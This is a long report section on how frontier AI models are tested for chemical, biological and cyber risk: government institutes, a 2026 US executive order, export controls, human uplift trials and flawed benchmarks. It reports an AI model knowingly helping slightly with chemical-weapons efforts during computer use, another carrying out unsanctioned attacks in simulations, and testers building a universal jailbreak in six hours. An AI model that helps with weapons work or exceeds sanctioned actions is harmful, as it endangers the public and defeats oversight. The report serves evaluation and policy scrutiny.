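Industrial chemists could write questions about scaling up and handling without any knowledge of weapons. Deciding which of these problems would stop an attacker is harder and requires someone from a defence laboratory or with similar experience. The law is less of an obstacle here than in nuclear work, because chemical weapons information has no general equivalent of Restricted Data. Particular defence findings can still be classified, and a published test could help attackers. These are plausible reasons for the lack of public baselines, though developers' preference for biology probably matters too.

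### Claude Opus 4.6 and requests about chemical weapons

A knowledge test also can't show whether a model will help when it should refuse. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model was more susceptible to misuse when it operated a computer by clicking and typing in a graphical interface. In some tests it knowingly helped "in small ways" with efforts to develop chemical weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same weakness.

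Developers often train and test refusals mainly in conversation, where a dangerous request comes as a question. When an agent works through a spreadsheet or an order form, the same purpose is spread over many routine steps, and the agent may carry on with them. A test that used only questions and answers would have missed this.

Judging whether the model's help mattered takes a chemist. Filling in a form could save an attacker a few minutes, while suggesting a substitute for an unavailable ingredient could remove the main obstacle. A software engineer reading the transcript might consider both minor.

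## Government institutes that test models before release

NNSA tests models only for nuclear and radiological risk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test for a wider range of risks, and several developers give them access to new models before release.

### Two institutes that cannot demand a model

The British government set up AISI in 2023, at first as a taskforce with £100 million in funding. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. According to AISI's published updates, by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, hired 23 researchers since October 2023 and begun testing models before release. By May 2024, its technical team had grown to more than 30 people.

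CAISI is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until their governments renamed them in 2025.

No law requires developers to give either institute their models, so both rely on voluntary agreements. CAISI announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with those three companies on 5 May 2026. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day and already had arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

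AISI does not need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 it found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But such tests happen too late to prevent a model's release.

### What government testers know

CAISI can draw on people who know what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who can take part in evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. There, a cleared evaluator could ask about particular equipment that a hostile state has been studying and keep the question and answer secret, whereas a contractor might ask whether a model can find flaws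 in ordinary business software.

The institutes also test models from competing companies, including unreleased ones. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That number doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, but developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

### The tests of GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave both institutes two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, one representative of the version it planned to launch and one that refused less. CAISI tested biology and cyber capabilities. AISI tested cyber capabilities and, separately, OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI published the dates of SecureBio's access but not the dates of either institute's, so outsiders can't tell how long the government tests lasted.

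For biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the government to test whether the model could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. Company tests more often concern novices. CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in dangerous capability compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5. The result is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had already applied its strong biological safeguards to GPT-5. The comparison may also have understated the new model's capability, since the checkpoint tested could still refuse some questions.

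CAISI's cyber specialists started with the launch version and, when it refused, switched to the less restricted one. They saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and in choosing targets. OpenAI's summary doesn't include scores or the number of specialists who took part.

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. These percentages match a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15, so each task would change a model's score by almost five points. AISI said that GPT-5.5's lead over the other models it had tested was within the margin of error.

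GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, and concluded that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once it had a way in. Performance was still rising at the highest computing budget AISI allowed, so an attacker who used more computing power might do better.

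### A jailbreak in six hours, and a fix AISI could not check

AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. Few criminals are as skilled as AISI's testers, so most may need longer. But once one person finds a jailbreak like this, anyone can copy it.

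OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times and gave AISI a version to test again. That version had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model on 23 April without that verification.

OpenAI's evidence for the final safeguards came from other outside testers it had engaged. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those testers had found and it had verified, but doesn't say whether AISI's jailbreak was among them. Even if it was, blocking a known attack is easier than withstanding another six hours of work by the people who devised it.

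Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts, but objected that a company could release a model before government testers had finished checking it and had no duty to act on what they found. Hashim added that the same was true of Anthropic.

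This criticism seems fair. AISI had done the difficult part by finding the weakness, and a few more days testing a corrected version would probably have shown whether OpenAI had fixed it. A delay would have had some downside for OpenAI, but nobody outside the company could require one. The voluntary system was still useful, since without it OpenAI might have launched the model with the original weakness.

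AISI published its own account of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, so readers did not depend entirely on OpenAI's summary.

### The executive order of June 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new system for reviewing models before release.

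*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

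Trump's executive order allows at most 30 days, barely longer than the minimum that the EU Code suggests for most cases. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was excellent at virology but ordinary at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

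The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order gives NIST's director only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. The NSA knows far more about real cyberattacks than NIST does, but it is much less used to explaining its methods in public.

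Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can calculate this number in advance, but it is a crude guide to how well a model can hack. A secret benchmark could measure the danger more directly, and developers could not train their models to pass it. But most of a developer's staff have no security clearance, so they may be unable to challenge a result they think is wrong. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

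### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The government restricted models before the new process was due. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One was Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model.

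American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this rule fits chatbots poorly. Users have only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access of this kind does not count as release. The department could instead have put the model's weights on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that it rescinded in May 2025.

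OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration.

Critics who otherwise disagree about regulation reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the voluntary programme was in practice involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, called the system arbitrary because officials acted after the release and followed no discernible rule. The administration may have had good evidence that the models were dangerous, but it had published no threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether it would have treated an equally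 capable model from another company the same way.

### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework for voluntary AI safety tests was finished, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Five weeks later, the White House still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

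Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

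In a letter of 30 October, the government said that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release no part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged or deliberative material.

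The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't seem to justify withholding how long a review lasts, what happens if a model crosses the threshold, or whether a company can appeal. Secrecy also limits what the public knows about NNSA's work on nuclear risk, but in that case the developer published an account of the method and some results.

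### Washington's influence over British testing

AISI depends heavily on models from American companies. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the United States had reviewed them. The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

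The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, but it showed that AISI can lose access for reasons unrelated to its work or the developer's wishes. An American developer that wants AISI to test its models may therefore need the US government's approval.

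### The EU's legal powers and the international network

The European Union can compel access to models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a provider to hand over documents. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying with the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or access to the source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

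The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so these powers will mostly matter afterwards. The office also lacks much of the secret knowledge that distinguishes government testing, because national governments hold most intelligence on weapons programmes and hostile hackers, so it will have to rely on outside experts, much as developers do.

| Tester | Basis for access | When it can test | What the public can see |
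|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | Its own reports and summaries by developers |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | Summaries by developers and some joint reports with AISI |
| NSA-led framework | Voluntary on paper | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The executive order, but not the framework |
| EU AI Office | Law, backed by fines | Mostly after release | The criteria for which models the rules cover |

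All three governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other seven members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, get a model's best performance and make results comparable. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold weapons-related questions and details of jailbreaks.

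The network can make its members' results easier to compare, but it has no power to obtain models. China is not a member, so the network gives them no way to test unreleased Chinese models.

### How far to trust a government's verdict

AISI and CAISI do not sell the models they test, and they can consult people no company could hire. AISI has also published findings that were probably unwelcome to developers. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, a finding that a firm seeking OpenAI's next contract might have hesitated to publish.

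*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that even the voluntary American system could lead to a stronger one. A government can't enforce a limit on dangerous models without a way to measure whether a model has crossed it, and the order requires officials to develop one.

The objections concern the governments more than the testers. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider pattern of governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. The administration also had a quarrel with Anthropic, one of the companies under review, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk. Allen says the administration retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. This doesn't prove that the June restrictions were a punishment, but outsiders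 can't rule that out, because the officials had a known grievance and acted on secret evidence.

Political leaders can also change who runs an institute. In April 2026, the Commerce Department was reportedly bringing in Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but changed its mind before Burns had finished joining. It instead appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. A developer's engineers will be less candid with an institute if they expect its leadership and priorities to change every year.

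The NSA has a further conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks, so it may want the abilities it is supposed to treat as dangerous, and it was reportedly already using Claude Mythos Preview in April. Even if it rated a model's hacking skill accurately, it might prefer to keep the model for itself and selected partners rather than have the developer make it safer for everyone.

Taking part also carries risks for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies could face more probing questions about how they built their models, and that government systems holding those details would attract hackers.

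Governments are probably the best judges of whether a model would help a hostile state, because only they know much of what such a state can already do. It is less clear that they are the best judges of whether a company should release the model, because that decision also affects their own security agencies, their relations with allies and their disputes with the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely because they trust an institution. The same standard could apply to government testers. The US government could publish the framework's procedures while keeping its questions classified, and let congressional reviewers with security clearances check whether the government applied the same threshold to every company.

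## University partners and trials with human participants

Testing whether a chatbot helps an ordinary person do laboratory work requires putting people in a laboratory, giving half of them the chatbot and comparing the results. AI companies have little experience with such experiments, while universities and national laboratories run them routinely.

### What research institutions supply

Most AI companies have no biology laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, had everything needed to test whether ChatGPT helped beginners with a three-day procedure: the equipment and materials, a technician who checked beforehand that the task was possible, and a mass spectrometer to confirm the product. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. OpenAI's *Preparing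 for future AI capabilities in biology* lists national laboratories among the company's outside experts.

Research institutions also have ethics boards, which check that participants know the risks and are free to leave. The Los Alamos board approved the study before anyone enrolled. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that the United States may not require this review for research without federal funding, so a company could run a trial without it. They recommend a formal review anyway because it helps establish that the research is legitimate.

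Academics bring methods from medicine, such as registering the main outcome in advance so that nobody can pick the most favourable comparison afterwards. They are also used to publishing, but when a trial involves dangerous skills, they have to decide what to leave out. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication.

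Trials can also take place outside universities. Most of Hong's team work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a private ethics board approved their protocol. Outside researchers often need a developer's cooperation to test a model that the public can't use. Los Alamos paid for its study from its own research budget, while OpenAI provided the models and technical help.

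### How an uplift trial works

Hong and colleagues studied whether language models helped beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. They advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They enrolled 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Half came from biological fields, so they may have been better prepared than a typical member of the public.

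An independent statistician then randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody measures, such as patience or steady hands. If participants had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might all have asked for the AI.

The control group had the internet but no AI tools. The researchers blocked the AI summaries in search results, and also blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask other people for help. The other group had the same internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the models with help that a search engine would have given.

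Asking beginners to make a dangerous virus would be unethical, so researchers substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills. In this trial, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

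Participants submitted their samples under code names. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment shuffled the samples from both groups together, so the graders couldn't tell which came from participants with AI access. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the success threshold for producing the virus. They still didn't know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen a threshold that favoured one group.

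### Written plans, 2023 to 2025

The early exercises tested what people could produce in writing. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

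The class had no control group, so nobody knows how much the students would have found in an hour with a search engine. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative, not a rigorous experiment. The chatbots also overlooked a requirement that makes one of the four viruses much harder to produce, and the students were unlikely to notice the omission.

The policy research institute RAND added a control group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared 12 teams of three people playing attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. RAND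 multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so a plan that scored 9 for operations but 1 for biology would get 3 overall, rather than the simple average of 5.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the scores RAND published for every team, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the study could not rule out a moderate benefit.

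One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. RAND therefore added a team with experience of jailbreaking, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. The plan was also left out of the final round of scoring, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

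The same month, OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five tasks written by Gryphon Scientific, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon's graders did not know who had used the model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

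The experts, unlike the students, had a special version of GPT-4 that answered every question, which may explain why they appeared to benefit more. GPT-4 also appeared to make answers more complete, perhaps only because language models write at length while people leave out details they know.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) described a dispute over OpenAI's statistics. A researcher who tests ten outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result by luck, so researchers often apply a stricter standard to each. OpenAI did so, and critics objected that the results would have been significant at the usual level. Walsh also argued that both studies overstated their conclusions, because planning an attack or finding information about it is only part of carrying it out.

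By 2025, Anthropic was running planning trials with a version of Claude without safeguards, which avoided refusals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. According to Gupta and colleagues, participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

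Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that outsiders can't interpret this result because Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric. The internet group scored 25%, so a 2.53-fold increase implies a score of about 63%. But Anthropic had set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the internet group's score, which would be 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether scores above 100% were possible. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have reached that level.

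### Trials in a laboratory

Gupta and colleagues also list an eight-person laboratory pilot by Anthropic. The Los Alamos pilot was about as small, with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. They had to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three ChatGPT users completed all the steps, compared with one person in the control group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Mass spectrometry confirmed the product for three of the ChatGPT users and two people in the control group.

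These results are compatible with a large benefit or none. If ChatGPT had made no difference, its users would have had at least as large a lead on the first attempt about 26% of the time by chance. Specialists also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, help that a lone attacker could not count on.

The observations were more informative than the totals. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The version in the trial did not have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, although that would also inconvenience many students.

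Hong and colleagues ran their trial over eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Success rates on the three core tasks were 5.2% with language models (4 of 77 people) and 6.6% without (5 of 76), both well below the forecasts. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out that the models more than doubled the true success rate or cut it by three-quarters.

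The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and those with models finished about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

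The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be correct. Participants who used the models more did no better at the cell-growing task, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners learn more about handling cells by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

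The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result for work at a computer. On eight sets of biosecurity tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet by a factor of 4.16. They also outperformed experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this gain with the laboratory result. The two findings are compatible, since a model can give a beginner correct information without the skill to use it. A developer that relied only on the computer-based trial would probably overestimate the immediate danger from novices.

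### Amazon's and Reflection's trials

Developers have continued to run planning trials, which are cheaper and faster. The Amazon study covering all four CBRN fields recruited far more people than earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable plans. Four to six specialists rated each plan. Before collecting data, the team decided that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who revised an existing plan. The 10% minimum prevents a trivial difference from counting as material just because a large sample made it statistically significant.

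In November 2026, Reflection, a developer that publishes its models' weights, reported a much smaller trial of Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were already public. A specialist graded the plans against 14 criteria that Nemesys Insights had developed with outside experts.

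The Beam users averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi users 6.6, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial can't support this because it had no internet-only group. It compared Beam with Kimi because Reflection, like OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss, wanted to know how much its model would add to what anyone could already download. This was a reasonable question, but a low score for Beam could partly reflect refusals. In Reflection's own tests with BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Someone who downloads Beam can train it to stop refusing, so a trial with a helpful-only version would have been a better guide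 to the risk.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose 5% of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and a model would raise this to 10%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

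where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 5% and 10%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

A trial would therefore need about 860 people to detect a doubling of the risk reliably. Hong and colleagues had 153, which by the same formula gave them about a 22% chance of detecting a doubling, or about 32% with the less strict, one-sided test they used.

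The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Having 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Their pilot tests, like the experts' forecasts, had made the tasks look easier than they were.

The table uses the usual 5% and 80% standards for the trials. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, and a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is conventionally considered large. The Los Alamos and Reflection groups were too small for the approximate formula, so the table instead gives the result each would have needed for statistical significance.

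| Trial | Size of the groups | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2023 | No control group | Nothing, since it made no comparison |
| RAND, 2024 | 4 teams and 8 teams | A gain of about 1.7 points on the nine-point scale |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 25 and 25, for experts and students separately | A gain of about 0.8 standard deviations |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 each | A gain of about 1.4 standard deviations |
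| Los Alamos, 2025 | 5 and 5 | With one success in the control group, all five ChatGPT users would have had to succeed |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 76 and 77 | A rise from 5% to about 20% |
| Amazon, 2026 | About 45 with the model and 90 without, per field | A gain of about half a standard deviation, before correcting for multiple outcomes |
| Reflection, 2026 | 10 and 10 | With one non-zero score in one group, the other would have needed seven |

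When such small trials find no significant difference, they provide little evidence that a model is safe. But a trial large enough to detect a doubling would be very expensive. With 860 people each attending 39 four-hour sessions, it would require about 134,000 participant hours in the laboratory, compared with about 24,000 scheduled hours in the actual trial.

An easier task would reduce the number of people needed. If 20% of the control group succeeded, researchers could detect a doubling to 40% with about 80 people in each group. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a task that most people can do leaves no room for improvement. This advice works if the model's effect is very large. If the effect is more modest, almost everyone may fail such a hard task with or without help, as Hong and colleagues found.

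Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that people and circumstances vary too much for uplift studies to rely on statistical tests. They would rather record in detail where participants go wrong and how they use the AI. They recommend dividing the work into segments that every participant attempts, including those who failed the previous one. That would make much better use of a small group, and it could show a developer which kinds of help to block. But a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous still needs to know how large the effect is, and detailed observation of ten people can't establish that.

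### What a larger trial would still miss

By the time researchers publish a trial, better models are usually available. RAND reported in January 2024 on models from the previous summer. Participants in Hong's trial had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, partly because mistakes with DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles for participants, and newer specialised systems make fewer of them.

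Designing a trial, getting ethical approval, running it and interpreting the results can take months, so developers can't run one for every release. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running large trials occasionally, finding out exactly where models help, and turning those situations into automated tests for later models. These tests would be quick, but they would measure only the kinds of help that older models gave. They could miss a new model's help with a step that everyone in the original trial had failed.

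The stand-in tasks also leave out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants in Hong's trial had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. The participants also worked on separate, partly simplified tasks and never had to combine them into a complete project. Both differences make success easier in the trial than in a real attack. But an attacker might spend years on a project and be much more determined than a student paid by the hour. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the success rates in a trial are not estimates of how often real attacks would succeed.

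Most of these trials recruited novices, because there are many of them and a model could in principle give them abilities they don't have. But people with some scientific training may be more dangerous, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review also suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Anthropic found signs of this in a planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully workable.

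No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of trained biologists. Hong's trial could be repeated with biology graduates and current models. The new trial would probably need fewer participants, because more of the control group would finish the tasks.

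## Failures of tests written without enough domain knowledge

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so developers judge most new models by how they answer written questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Outsiders have found serious faults in the questions, the answer keys and the human scores that developers compare models against. Some make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous. A lack of domain knowledge explains only some of these faults, and hiring another virologist won't fix one that arose because reviewers had too little time.

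### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many academic fields wrote to find the limits of AI models. The organisers barred questions about weapons, but the set still shows how often expert-written questions in chemistry and biology have faulty answers.

In 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. If all of those answers were wrong, someone with perfect knowledge of the literature would score about 71% on these questions.

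The organisers had not required reviewers to check an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. They made the problem worse by keeping only questions that leading models got wrong, because a model will almost always be marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted questions had a mistaken key and models could answer 60% of the other 90. The filter would keep 36 sound questions and all 10 faulty ones, so 22% of the finished set would be faulty. If models could answer 90% of the sound questions, the faulty share would be 53%, so this way of building a hard test becomes less reliable as models improve.

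Phan and colleagues replied with their own review, in which they estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers in the whole exam and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one expert's objection was enough to count against a question. Counting every objection probably overstates the problem, since reviewers make mistakes too. If three reviewers each wrongly objected to 3% of the sound questions, that alone would raise the rate from 18% to 25%. But in a narrow speciality, the only reviewer who objects may also be the only one who knows the answer.

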